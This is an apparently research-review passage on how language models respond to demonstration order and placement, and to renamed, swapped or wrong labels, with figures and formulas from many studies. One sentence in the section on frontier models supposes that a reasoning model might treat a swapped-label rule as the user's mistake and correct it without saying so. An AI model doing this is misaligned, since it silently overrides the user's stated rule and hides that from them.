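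Two points is far less than the swings of 2021, but the 2021 figures were gaps between the best and worst orders, which are always larger than a standard deviation. Some models also varied much more than average on particular tasks. GPT-5-nano varied by less than one point on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but by six points when sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 topics. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters varied by almost nine points on the same sorting task.

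Some of a two-point spread is also chance. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, independently under each order. Then no order is better than any other, but accuracy on 500 questions would still have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 500} \approx 0.02$, or about two points. So the spread alone doesn't show that some orders are better.

### How many answers change

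Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, audited 18 models that accept both text and images, including Claude Opus 4.7, ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They showed each model every item in six orders and counted a flip if any of the six answers differed. The average flip rate across models was 24% for reordered images, 26% for retrieved documents, 36% for answer options, 41% for passages of evidence and 50% for mixtures of text and images. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest average flip rate, at 13.4%.

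Paruchuri and colleagues tested demonstration order separately, in a side experiment on only the two Gemini models. Reordering the demonstrations changed at most 0.5% of answers on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, but 32% to 54% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. They attribute the difference to mathematics problems having one right answer, whereas many different programs can solve the same task. If they are right, many of the changed HumanEval answers are switches between equally good programs.

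The researchers controlled for randomness when reordering options, images and evidence, but not demonstrations. The two Gemini models changed 20% and 21% of their answers across six orders of the medical evidence passages, and 11% and 15% when the researchers repeated one order six times. So more than half of the changes across orders would have occurred without reordering.

Flip rates can be large even when accuracy spreads are small, because changes in opposite directions cancel. If switching between two orders changes 100 of 500 answers (a flip rate of 20%) from right to wrong or from wrong to right, with each direction equally likely, the typical gap in accuracy is only about $\sqrt{100} = 10$ questions, or two percentage points. There is little evidence on flips for demonstrations in current assistants, and the figures for options and documents are not a substitute.

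### More demonstrations help in classification but not in reasoning

Newer models can take in hundreds of demonstrations. Several studies, including *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026), have found that order matters less in classification as demonstrations are added. Chung, Liu and colleagues then tested demonstrations with worked reasoning, each made of a question, the steps of a solution and the answer. With these, the differences in performance between five random orders grew as the number of demonstrations increased.

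Their repeat of the experiment with a fresh sample of demonstrations supports a weaker claim. These are the standard deviations of accuracy across five orders, in percentage points:

| Model and task | 16 demonstrations | 32 | 64 | 90 or 128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 14B, geometry | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 |
| Qwen3 8B, number theory | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 |
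| Qwen3 14B, number theory | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Only the first row rises steadily, and the last ends slightly below where it started. A standard deviation from five orders is a rough estimate, easily off by a third. The safer conclusion is that adding worked reasoning, unlike adding examples in classification, doesn't make the order effect fade.

Chung and colleagues think the reason is that models learn a procedure from worked examples and don't just match patterns. In one test, they kept every geometry question and answer but replaced the reasoning in each demonstration with the steps from the first. This made little difference with 16 demonstrations, but with 128 it lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 14B from 73.1% to 70.6%, so the model was making some use of the steps.

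If models do learn from the steps, they might learn more when each example leads naturally to the next. To test this, Chung and colleagues turned each demonstration into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. An ordered list of demonstrations then traces a path. If $a$ is the step that leads to a demonstration and $b$ the step from there to the next one, the angle $\theta$ of the turn between them is given by

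$$\cos\theta = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

An angle of zero means the path continues straight, and a large angle means it turns sharply. The method searches for an order with short steps and few sharp turns.

The smooth order raised accuracy most for GPT-5.2 on geometry with 64 demonstrations, from 75.37% to 80.79%, a gain of 5.42 points. With 128 demonstrations, the gain for the same model and task was only 0.21 points. Over all 24 combinations of two models, three tasks and four numbers of demonstrations, the smooth order raised accuracy in 18 and lowered it in five, with an average gain of about 1.6 points.

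A control experiment gives better evidence that the turns themselves matter. The researchers built a second order that also kept similar demonstrations close together but made the turns as sharp as possible. The smooth order beat the abrupt one in all 16 comparisons, by between 0.2 and 7.7 points. But in five of the 16, the original order did better than the smooth one. So abrupt sequences clearly hurt performance, but smoothing an ordinary sequence may not help much.

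### Moving the whole block

A developer also has to decide where in the prompt the demonstrations go. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, kept five demonstrations in a fixed order and moved them as a block between four places. They tested ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam benchmark, the average accuracy was as follows:

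| Place of the demonstrations | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No demonstrations | 0.336 |
| Start of the system prompt | 0.689 |
| End of the system prompt | 0.695 |
| Start of the user's message, before the query | 0.687 |
| End of the user's message, after the query | 0.452 |

Cobbina and Zhou found that placing demonstrations early did best on average across all their tasks, but the three positions before the query don't differ significantly here. The large drop comes from putting the demonstrations after the query. The score without demonstrations is surprisingly low for a group that includes models with 70 billion parameters or more. Many of those answers were probably in a form that the scoring program didn't accept, so demonstrations may have raised scores largely by showing the expected format.

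Individual answers changed more than the averages. In the most extreme case, moving the block of demonstrations changed 45.5% of Qwen 1.5B's predictions on a news classification task. Larger models were usually steadier, and some did better with the demonstrations after the query. On school mathematics, that placement helped Llama 3 70B far more than putting them at the start of the prompt. Cobbina and Zhou conclude that no single placement is always best and advise users to test placements instead of relying on a default.

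### Why the order affects the model

Language models use a step called *attention* to update the internal state of each token with information from other tokens. In most models, that information can come only from earlier tokens. The model can therefore use the other three film reviews when processing "Loud, confused and far too long" if that review comes last, but not if it comes first. Changing the order of the reviews changes their internal states, which may affect the model's answer.

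One-way attention probably also explains much of the harm from putting demonstrations after the query. The model processes the query before the demonstrations that show what the task is. Later tokens can attend to the query, but the query's own states contain no information from the demonstrations.

The second cause is position encoding. When Chlon and colleagues restarted the position signals at each demonstration, as the previous section described, most of the variation across orders disappeared on a task where order was irrelevant. The signals must therefore have caused most of that variation.

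Pham, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Selection and Ordering of In-Context Demonstrations via Prompt Embedding Clustering*, studied how one-way attention and position encoding interact. They put five demonstrations in all 120 orders and recorded the internal state from which the model predicts its next token. These states tended to cluster by which demonstration came first and, more weakly, by which came last. The researchers then trained small models from scratch with and without each feature. One-way attention gave extra weight to the beginning of the prompt, while combining it with position encoding gave extra weight to the end.

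They also prove, for an idealized model, that two prompts with the same first token end up in the same internal state if the model has enough layers. The first token's state doesn't depend on later tokens, so it is the same in both prompts at every layer, and the states of all the other tokens converge towards it. This helps explain why the beginning of a prompt matters, but it can't explain the differences between orders of the film prompt. All 24 orders begin with "Review", so the idealized model would end up in the same state for all of them.

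Pham and colleagues found a stronger effect from the first demonstration, while Zhao and colleagues found a bias toward the label of the last. These findings are compatible because Pham and colleagues compared the model's internal states, whereas Zhao and colleagues looked at which label it gives. Two prompts that share a first demonstration can produce similar internal states without the model favoring that demonstration's label.

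Training data probably contributes too. In ordinary text, the nearest words are often the most useful for predicting the next one, so training would tend to make a model rely on them. Cobbina and Zhou suggest that instruction-tuning data usually puts demonstrations in fixed places, which would adapt models to those positions.

### Searching for a good order

If a developer has labelled test cases, the simplest way to find a good order is to try many and keep the best. Li and colleagues tried 128 orders on a development set of 1,000 labelled questions, separate from the final test. They report that the order that scored best reached about 99% of the accuracy of the best possible choice in classification, and over 95% in tasks with free-form answers. About 250 development questions were enough.

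Those percentages make the search look better than it is, because a random order already comes close to the best one. On GSM8K, averaged over 11 models, a random order scored 42.6%, the order chosen on the development set 44.3% and the best order in hindsight 46.4%. The search recovered less than half of the possible gain, though part of the gap to the best order is luck on the test questions. The search did better when the task was sorting newspaper articles by topic, gaining 4.7 of a possible 5.8 points. That is good evidence that some orders really are better for a given model and task, which the accuracy spread alone couldn't show.

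Li and colleagues also applied the best order for GSM8K to MATH, a set of competition problems, and the best order for MATH to GSM8K. Neither did better than a random order. They conclude that good orders are specific to a dataset, but this result was almost inevitable. They had sorted the demonstrations alphabetically, so an "order" here is a rule such as "put the alphabetically fifth problem first", and there is no reason such a rule should help with a different set of problems.

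Lu and colleagues found a way to search without labelled cases. It works in four steps:

1. Put the demonstrations in every order and have the model continue each prompt, which produces new made-up inputs.
2. Collect these inputs and discard the labels the model gave them, since they may be wrong.
3. For each order, have the model label all the collected inputs, and record the share $p^v$ that gets each label $v$.
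4. Keep the orders with the highest entropy, $-\sum_v p^v \log p^v$, which is largest when the model uses all labels equally often.

The method rejects orders that make a model give nearly everything the same label. For the largest GPT-2 on SST-2, it raised accuracy from 66.8% to 81.8%, while choosing the order using the true labels gave 86.1%. But the method relies on the labels being about equally common. If 95% of the messages a company receives are harmless, an order that labels half of them as fraud would get the top score.

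Trying every order is practical only for a few demonstrations. Pham and colleagues use their clusters to shorten the search. They search mainly over the first and last positions, because the demonstrations there matter most. This cut computing time by 92% to nearly 100%, with accuracy close to that of a full search.

These methods find an order that works well and keep it, but none of them makes a model less sensitive to order. That's fine for a company that writes its own prompt, but it doesn't help a user who pastes examples into a chat in whatever order they come to mind.

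### When the order means something

Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) write in *The Order Effect* that "One necessary requirement for reasoning is order independence." This is reasonable for the tasks on which they tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same, but it is too strong as a general rule. Their own examples of cases where order sensitivity could be dangerous include the order in which a doctor prescribes medicines and the steps for assembling a machine. In both, changing the order changes the instruction, so it would be dangerous for a model to ignore it.

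Tests of order sensitivity can have the same flaw. When Paruchuri and colleagues checked one of their image collections, they found that 52 of its 70 items referred to an image by its position, with a phrase such as "the second image". Reordering the images changes the right answer to these items. Without the check, a model that answered correctly every time would have looked unstable.

When the order of demonstrations matters, the most common reason is probably that a later one corrects an earlier one. Suppose a user labels the review "Loud, confused and far too long" as positive, then labels it as negative two messages later. The user probably noticed a mistake, so the second label should replace the first. If the same two labels came from a database in no particular order, they would conflict.

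A model with a strong recency effect would seem to handle the correction well, but only because the correction comes last. A tester could check for this by adding an unrelated positive review after the correction. A model that merely follows the last label would then lean towards "positive" on every query, while one that had interpreted the correction correctly would still treat the loud, confused film as negative.

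Dated records are harder, because how much more weight recent labels should get depends on how fast things change. Suppose a company has labelled five similar complaints, from oldest to newest, as minor, minor, urgent, urgent, urgent. If its standards have stayed the same, the order doesn't matter. A simple estimate adds one imaginary case of each label and gives a probability of (3 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 0.57 that the next such complaint is urgent. If the standards may have drifted, older labels should count for less. Halving the weight of each label with every step back in time raises the estimate to 0.70. With the same weighting, the estimate would be 0.37 if the three urgent labels were the oldest.

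Giving somewhat more weight to recent examples is therefore sensible when standards change, but that doesn't justify as strong a bias as Zhao and colleagues found. After three positive labels and then one negative, the same halving rule gives "negative" a probability of 0.52 before the reader has looked at the new review. GPT-3 answered "negative" almost 90% of the time, although half the reviews were positive.

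Order has to matter only when it conveys information that the text does not, so a developer can often avoid the problem by writing the dates into the demonstrations. The model can then work out the sequence from the text, and shuffling the demonstrations should not change the answer. The same is true when a correction names the label it replaces.

A lesson depends more strongly on order when one example refers to another. If the second example begins "now apply the same rule to a longer film", it makes no sense before the first. But each of Chung and colleagues' geometry problems comes with its own complete solution, and the length of a side is the same whichever worked example the model reads first. By the test in the previous section, the model's answers shouldn't depend on the order, so it's a defect that they do.

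Chung and colleagues see it more favorably. They compare a smooth order to a good textbook, which moves from basic ideas to advanced ones. The comparison has some merit, since a student who reads the chapters in random order gets the same facts but learns less from them, and a model may likewise learn from the sequence itself. But order matters to both the student and the model because their ability to connect the material is limited, not because the order contains information about geometry.

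The experiment also doesn't show that models benefit from going from basic to advanced problems. Reversing a path doesn't change its turning angles, so a sequence ordered from easiest to hardest is exactly as smooth as its reverse. To test for a benefit, one would have to compare the two orders.

A developer can reasonably choose an order that helps, whether one calls the effect learning or a defect. Work to make models less sensitive to order should aim for a model that does as well under any order as it now does under a good one. A model could also give the same answers under every order by doing as badly under the smooth order as under the abrupt one, which for GPT-5.2 on geometry with 16 demonstrations would mean scoring 72.7% instead of 80.4%.

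## Renamed and swapped labels

A model's answers should stay the same when a developer reorders the film reviews (invariance), but should change to match when the developer renames the labels (equivariance). If "positive" becomes "A" and "negative" becomes "B" throughout the prompt, the model should answer "A" wherever it used to answer "positive", ideally with the same probability. Models do this best with synonyms such as "good", less well with neutral symbols such as "A", and worst with swapped labels, where praise is labelled "negative" and complaint "positive".

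People do swap labels in practice. For example, an investor who bets on falling share prices may well label bad news about a company "positive".

### What a complete renaming involves

The renaming has to cover the whole prompt. If the demonstrations use "A" and "B" but the instruction still uses "positive or negative", the prompt is inconsistent, and a strange answer is weak evidence about equivariance. Some of the experiments below have this problem.

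### Synonyms and neutral symbols

When a label is replaced with a synonym, the model can still rely on the word's meaning, but the choice of word still matters. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, cites earlier work in which changing "positive" to "great" could move accuracy by tens of percentage points. *SALSA* (2025) reports that, without demonstrations, accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another varied substantially with the tokens used as labels. Training on the task removed most of this variation. Part of the effect may come from a bias toward common words, whatever they mean.

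When the labels are neutral symbols, the model must learn from the demonstrations which symbol stands for which class. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) replaced the labels of seven tasks with "foo" and "bar" or similar words. They tested five families of models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, usually with 16 demonstrations per class. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM did no better than guessing with 8 or 62 billion parameters, but clearly better with 540 billion. On film reviews, even small models beat guessing.

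Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, used "A" for negative and "B" for positive, then the reverse, and models learned both about equally easily. The models learned the letters more slowly than the ordinary labels but faster than the ordinary labels when swapped. So the difficulty of learning swapped labels comes from the meanings the labels already have.

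Models do readily drop the original labels. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave base models eight demonstrations of a task that normally has the answers "dog" and "cat", but labeled them with nonsense words drawn at random from a set of five. When the query described a dog, the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on the five nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu counts this as a failure because random nonsense shouldn't give the model any information about the task. That seems too harsh, since all eight answers in the prompt were nonsense words and most readers would expect the ninth to be one too. But the labels followed no rule, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have picked the right new word.

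### Swapped labels and model size

Wei and colleagues also swapped the labels in the demonstrations but scored the answers by the original labels. On a two-label task, a model that is normally right 90% of the time should score 10% if it follows the swap perfectly. A score of about 50% means the model follows neither the original nor the swapped labels reliably.

The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the swap in 77.5% of cases. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%. The GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion parameters, fell only to about the level of guessing, as did the instruction-tuned versions of PaLM. Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override a word's meaning emerges with size and that instruction tuning weakens it. Training on arbitrary labels later restored this ability, according to *Symbol tuning improves in-context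 learning in language models* (2023). The conclusion about size is partly circular, since Wei and colleagues count the largest GPT-3 model as "small" because it behaved like a small one.

Comparing models within one family gives cleaner evidence. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, tested four sizes of the base model Qwen3 with 12 demonstrations on four simple tasks, such as telling sentences about animals from sentences about food. They measured the *margin*, the log-probability of the label that the demonstrations support minus that of the other label. The margin is zero when the model has no preference and negative when it prefers the other label. At a margin of 1, the supported label is about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

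Each prompt appeared once with the ordinary labels and once with the same words swapped, which lets Gao and Gao split the margin in two:

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{ordinary}} + M_{\text{swapped}}}{2} \qquad P = \frac{M_{\text{ordinary}} - M_{\text{swapped}}}{2}$$

$R$ is the part that follows the demonstrations, and $P$ is the part that follows the meaning of the words. A perfectly equivariant model would have the same margin in both versions, so $P$ would be zero.

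| Parameters | Ordinary labels | "foo" and "bar" | Swapped labels | $R$ | $P$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | 0.32 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 1.62 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 2.43 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

The larger models follow swapped labels better because the effect of the demonstrations grows faster with size than the effect of word meaning, which also grows. Even the largest of the four is far from equivariant. On average, it gives the right label about 850 times the probability of the wrong one with ordinary labels, but less than three times with swapped ones. It also does better with "foo" and "bar" than with swapped words, so someone with an unusual rule would probably do better to invent new labels than to reverse familiar ones.

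Gao and Gao also looked for the parts of the network responsible. They removed attention heads, the units that carry out attention, one at a time. Removing some of them strengthened the influence of word meaning, so these heads normally weaken it. Their combined effect rose from 1.7 in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest. Gao and Gao identify this effect as the quantity that rises with the margin on swapped labels. But the combined effect of the heads that support the demonstrated label also grew with each increase in model size, and four models are too few to separate the two explanations.

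Their result on instruction tuning differs somewhat from that of Wei and colleagues. In the tuned version of the 4-billion-parameter model, both parts were about two and a half times as large as in the base model, at 7.30 for $R$ and 6.75 for $P$. The margin on swapped labels was 0.55, slightly better than the base model's 0.35. Instruction tuning seems to have made this model more confident overall without much changing the balance between the two parts.

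### Do the old meanings ever fade?

Kossen and colleagues tested models from the LLaMa and Falcon families on nine tasks, with between zero demonstrations and as many as fit in the prompt. They dispute the claim that small models don't change their predictions when shown swapped labels. When a model could do a task, it usually learned the swapped labels well enough to do better than guessing.

The models were much less certain of these answers, though. Kossen and colleagues measured this by the entropy of the label probabilities, which rises with uncertainty. On the SST-2 film reviews, swapping the labels raised entropy by 0.52 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and by 0.17 for the 70-billion version. When the task was sorting news by topic, the larger model had the bigger increase, at 1.00 compared with 0.75.

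The uncertainty also leveled off as demonstrations accumulated. Kossen and colleagues infer that the meanings learned in training have a permanent effect that no number of demonstrations can overcome. An ideal learner would keep becoming more certain, since each new demonstration contradicts the old meaning. The leveling off is evidence that the model is not an ideal learner, but "permanent" may overstate the result, because the experiment stopped when the prompt was full.

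### An override rate that could only be zero

Krishna Kumar tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, using one, two, four or eight demonstrations. The table shows how often four of the models still gave the ordinary label on SST-2 after seeing demonstrations with swapped labels.

| Model | 1 demonstration | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
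| Llama 3.1 8B, Instruct | 86.6% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 90.1% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% |

With eight swapped-label demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave the ordinary label in 47.4% of its valid answers and followed the swapped rule in 52.6%, so it applied neither rule reliably. With correctly labeled demonstrations, it was right 92.5% of the time. The swapped-label average doesn't show whether the model was inconsistent on every review or followed the swapped rule with some sets of demonstrations and not with others.

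The paper's headline result is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model and every task. Krishna Kumar concludes that demonstrations can't override the meaning of labels in models of this size. But the zero follows from the definition. Write $y^*$ for the true label of a query, $\phi(y^*)$ for its swapped version and $\hat{y}$ for the model's answer. The rate is

$$P\bigl(\hat{y} = y^* \ \text{and}\ \hat{y} = \phi(y^*)\bigr)$$

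A swap always changes the label, so no answer can count. For a favorable review, the answer would have to be both "positive" and "negative". A model would score zero whether it followed the swapped rule perfectly or ignored the demonstrations completely, so the rate gives no information about models.

The abstract describes the rate as "correctness under flipped semantics", which the paper measures under another name, "prompt alignment". The 52.6% comes from this measure. By the same measure, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B followed the swap in 62.6% of cases, and the share was still rising steeply at eight demonstrations. The results show that these models can learn a swap, but only slowly and unevenly. They also fit Wei and colleagues' finding that base models follow swaps more readily than tuned ones.

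Results are less encouraging for tasks with more than two labels. For news topics, Krishna Kumar shifted each of the four labels by one, so that world news became "sports", sports became "business" and so on. With eight demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave the true topic in 43.9% of cases and the shifted one in 20.8%. The remaining 35.3% matched neither, so the demonstrations had weakened the model's use of the old rule more than they had taught it the new one.

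Every prompt also kept its ordinary instruction, such as to classify the sentiment of the review "as POS or NEG". A model that called a favorable review "POS" was following that instruction. The renaming was therefore incomplete, and the experiment partly measures how models respond when the instruction and the demonstrations conflict.

### How many demonstrations a swap takes

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave models up to 128 demonstrations and fitted a formula to the results. It treats the demonstrations as evidence for a new rule against an old one. After $N$ demonstrations, the log of the odds in favor of the new rule is

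$$\log o = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the starting point, which is negative when the model favors the old rule. $\gamma$ measures the strength of the evidence, and $\alpha$ how quickly further demonstrations lose their effect. If $\alpha$ is zero, every demonstration counts equally, as it would for an ideal learner with independent demonstrations. The new rule overtakes the old one when the log odds reach zero, at

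$$N^* = \left(-\frac{b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Suppose that $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. These are invented values, but they show how the curve behaves:

| Demonstrations | Probability of following the swap |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 0.98 |

A test that stopped at eight demonstrations would suggest that this model can't learn the swap. A stronger bias toward the old meaning delays the crossover more than proportionally. If $b$ were −6 instead of −4, the crossover would come at 36 demonstrations instead of 16.

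In most of their experiments, Bigelow and colleagues asked a model to answer questions as someone with a certain personality would. They also tried swapped labels, using sentences from financial news marked positive, neutral or negative. Llama 3.1 8B needed substantially more demonstrations for the swapped labels than for the personalities. The formula predicted the model's average behavior well, with a correlation of 0.96 on held-out data. But the experiment also varied a direct intervention on the model's internal states, so the correlation doesn't show how well the formula predicts the effect of demonstrations alone. Bigelow and colleagues didn't try swapped labels on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which picked up personalities after just a few demonstrations.

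The formula doesn't quite match the results of Kossen and colleagues. It has no ceiling, so with enough demonstrations the model would become certain of the new rule. But in the invented example, the last 28 demonstrations add only 0.10 to the probability. In a prompt of limited length, such a slow rise can be hard to tell from a permanent limit.

Models without attention can also learn a swap. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) compared seven models of about 1 billion parameters. Three were standard attention models (transformers), two were state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text instead of looking back at each earlier token, and two combined both designs. They consistently replaced each right answer with one of the wrong options in both the demonstrations and the scoring. All seven models did better with these demonstrations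 than without any, and the attention models improved the most.

That gain is easy to overrate because a model can improve and still give the ordinary answer more often than the swapped one. On a two-label task, a model that normally gets 80% right would start at 20% under swapped scoring. If demonstrations raised it to 40%, it would gain 20 points but still give the ordinary answer 60% of the time.

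### Stating the new meaning in words

A user can also say what a label means, which works fairly well when the statement is blunt. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), researchers redefined words for a model and then had it complete sentences. For instance, they told it "letter means mouse" and gave it "The cat chased the tiny gray". Across 870 word pairs, the average probability of the redefined word rose from 0% to 59%, and the average probability of the original word fell from 18% to 2%.

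Models follow new definitions much less often when the definitions are part of a longer document. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, took three codebooks that political scientists use to classify texts and attached each definition to a different label, so the definition of a rally might appear under "march". On 200 news reports of protests, with no worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B followed the new definitions in 24.5% of cases and kept to the original labels in 57%. On sentences from party platforms, with 49 categories, it never followed the new definitions.

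Perhaps the difference is that "letter means mouse" is an explicit change of meaning. In the codebooks, the labels and definitions just don't match, which a model could treat as a mistake. But an explicit statement isn't always enough: when Kossen and colleagues told their models that the labels were swapped, it helped at first but made no difference once the prompt contained many demonstrations.

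Mishra and colleagues got far better results when the demonstrations also used the new labels. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. With every definition moved and the demonstrations relabeled to match, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored between 0.49 and 0.70 on the three datasets, compared with 0.55 to 0.77 under the original labels.

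The model may not have understood the new definitions any better, though. A search program had picked demonstrations similar to each query, and on average half to three quarters of them shared one label, so copying the most common label would have been right much of the time.

### Frontier and reasoning models

There don't seem to be any published swapped-label tests on the frontier or reasoning models of 2026. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), one of the closest studies, tested whether frontier reasoning models could use meanings that existed only in the prompt. Many did much better than open models, but none solved the task completely. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), another close study, tested models on altered images that contradict what they learned in training. Demonstrations helped a lot,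 but the version of Qwen3-VL that reasons before answering did no better than the one that doesn't. The right answer was visible in those images, whereas a swapped label is supported only by the demonstrations.

Results from small models are a poor guide to how today's strongest models handle swapped labels. The strongest models could surely apply a swapped rule if it were stated plainly, but their behavior is harder to predict when only the demonstrations show the rule. A reasoning model could infer that praise is labeled "negative" in this prompt and apply that rule from then on, which would make a swap almost as easy as any other renaming. It could also treat the swap as the user's mistake and correct the labels without saying so.

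## Wrong labels: a mistake or a new rule?

Suppose a user's demonstrations include the review "Two hours I will never get back" with the label "positive". The user may have made a slip, or may want complaints marked "positive", like the investor in the previous section who profits when prices fall. Or the labels may be worthless, for example because someone sorted one column of a spreadsheet but not the other. An assistant should ignore a slip and follow a deliberate rule. If the labels are worthless, it should fall back on its zero-shot answer and tell the user. One odd label is rarely enough to tell which of these has happened, but a few more often are.

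### How quickly the evidence adds up

Imagine a reader who starts out 98% sure of the ordinary rule and gives 1% each to a swapped rule and to random labels. Under either rule, 5% of the labels are slips. If the labels are random, each one is a coin toss. When $m$ of $n$ labels contradict the ordinary rule, Bayes' rule gives the explanations these weights:

$$\text{ordinary: } 0.98 \times 0.05^m \times 0.95^{n-m}$$

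$$\text{swapped: } 0.01 \times 0.95^m \times 0.05^{n-m}$$

$$\text{random: } 0.01 \times 0.5^n$$

Dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives its probability. After one contradicting label, the weights are 0.049, 0.0095 and 0.005, so the probability of a swap is 0.0095 / 0.0635, or 15%.

| Labels seen | Labels that contradict the ordinary rule | Ordinary rule | Swapped rule | Random labels |
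| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 77% | 15% | 8% |
| 2 | 2 | 18% | 65% | 18% |
| 3 | 3 | 1% | 86% | 13% |
| 8 | 8 | under 1% | 99% | 1% |
| 8 | 1 | over 99% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 8 | 3 | 71% | under 1% | 29% |
| 8 | 4 | 11% | under 1% | 89% |
| 8 | 6 | under 1% | 32% | 68% |

If every label contradicts the ordinary rule, two labels are enough to make a swap the most likely explanation. If four of eight labels contradict it, both the ordinary rule and the swapped rule would require four mistakes, so random labels become 89% likely.

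The figures depend on the starting assumptions. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) uses a similar calculation as a benchmark for prompts such as "happy is positive", with a 10% chance that a label is inconsistent. At that error rate, the chance of a swap after one, two and three contradictions would be 8%, 40% and 77%. The starting probability of a swap can matter more. If only one user in 10,000 swaps the labels, and everything else stays the same, a swap is only 63% likely even after eight contradictions out of eight.

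### Follow, ignore, ask or flag

A program that only predicts the next label should respond to random labels differently from an assistant. If four of the eight labels in a list contradict the ordinary ones, the program should give the ordinary label a probability of only 0.55 for the next item. But a user who pastes in a scrambled list presumably still wants the reviews sorted properly, so an assistant should give its zero-shot answer with about its usual confidence and mention that the labels look scrambled.

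An assistant should therefore adopt the swapped rule only when a swap is more likely than the other two explanations together. In a list of eight, that takes seven contradictions. With six, the ordinary answer is still the better guess, by 68% to 32%. With only one, the assistant can ignore the odd label but should point it out if the user plans to keep the list.

Asking the user helps most when the assistant's best guess is least certain. In the example, the best guess is wrong 15% of the time after one contradicting label, 35% after two, 14% after three, 7% after four and 0.6% after eight. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as an interruption, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of error is above 10%. It would then ask after one, two or three contradicting labels and stop at four. If a wrong answer is a hundred times as bad, it should keep asking until it has seen eight.

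Misjudging the rule also does more harm when there are many queries, because the assistant gets nearly every answer wrong. A user with a thousand reviews to sort would gladly answer one question first. In an automated pipeline there may be nobody to ask, but the assistant can follow its best guess and flag it, for example by noting that it labeled praise "negative" because praise had that label in all the examples.

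The calculation estimates which rule produced the labels, but not whether the user meant to use that rule. Suppose half of all swaps are accidents, such as mixing up the codes 0 and 1 when exporting a file. After eight contradictions, the chance that the user wants the swap is about 50%, and more demonstrations from the same file will not raise it. Only the user or other information in the prompt can settle the question.

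Facts can also sometimes settle whether unexpected labels are a mistake or a new rule. Users can decide what "positive" means in their own private lists, so the assistant should defer heavily to a consistent rule there. But consistent use can't make a programming command exist, so if eight code examples all use a nonexistent one, the assistant should correct it.

### How much do correct labels matter?

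Early experiments suggested that models hardly use the pairing of inputs and labels. Min and colleagues, whose altered prompts are described in the first section, gave models 16 demonstrations and replaced each correct label with one drawn at random from the allowed set. They tested six models, each with two scoring methods, on up to 26 datasets. For nearly all the models, performance fell by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

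Random labels do limited damage on a two-label task because about half are right by chance, so Min and colleagues also tested demonstrations with every label wrong. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, still kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations on multiple-choice questions. In classification it lost nearly 10 points, but still did better than with no demonstrations.

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab explains these results by treating the whole prompt as evidence about the task. Random labels remove the information in the input-label pairings, but the type of text, the set of labels and the format still indicate the right task. If the model learned that task in training, it can do it without the pairings.

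However, accuracy can't show whether the models detected that anything was wrong. In the worked example, even an ideal predictor of the next label would still choose the ordinary answer after four contradictions in eight, so its accuracy would stay about the same even though its confidence would fall from 0.95 to 0.55.

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, disputed the result a few months later. They argued that the averages hid large differences between tasks and that the outcome depended on the setup. They used accuracy where Min and colleagues had used an F1 score for classification, and they studied 17 classification datasets one by one. For each dataset, they varied the share $s$ of correct labels and fitted a straight line to accuracy:

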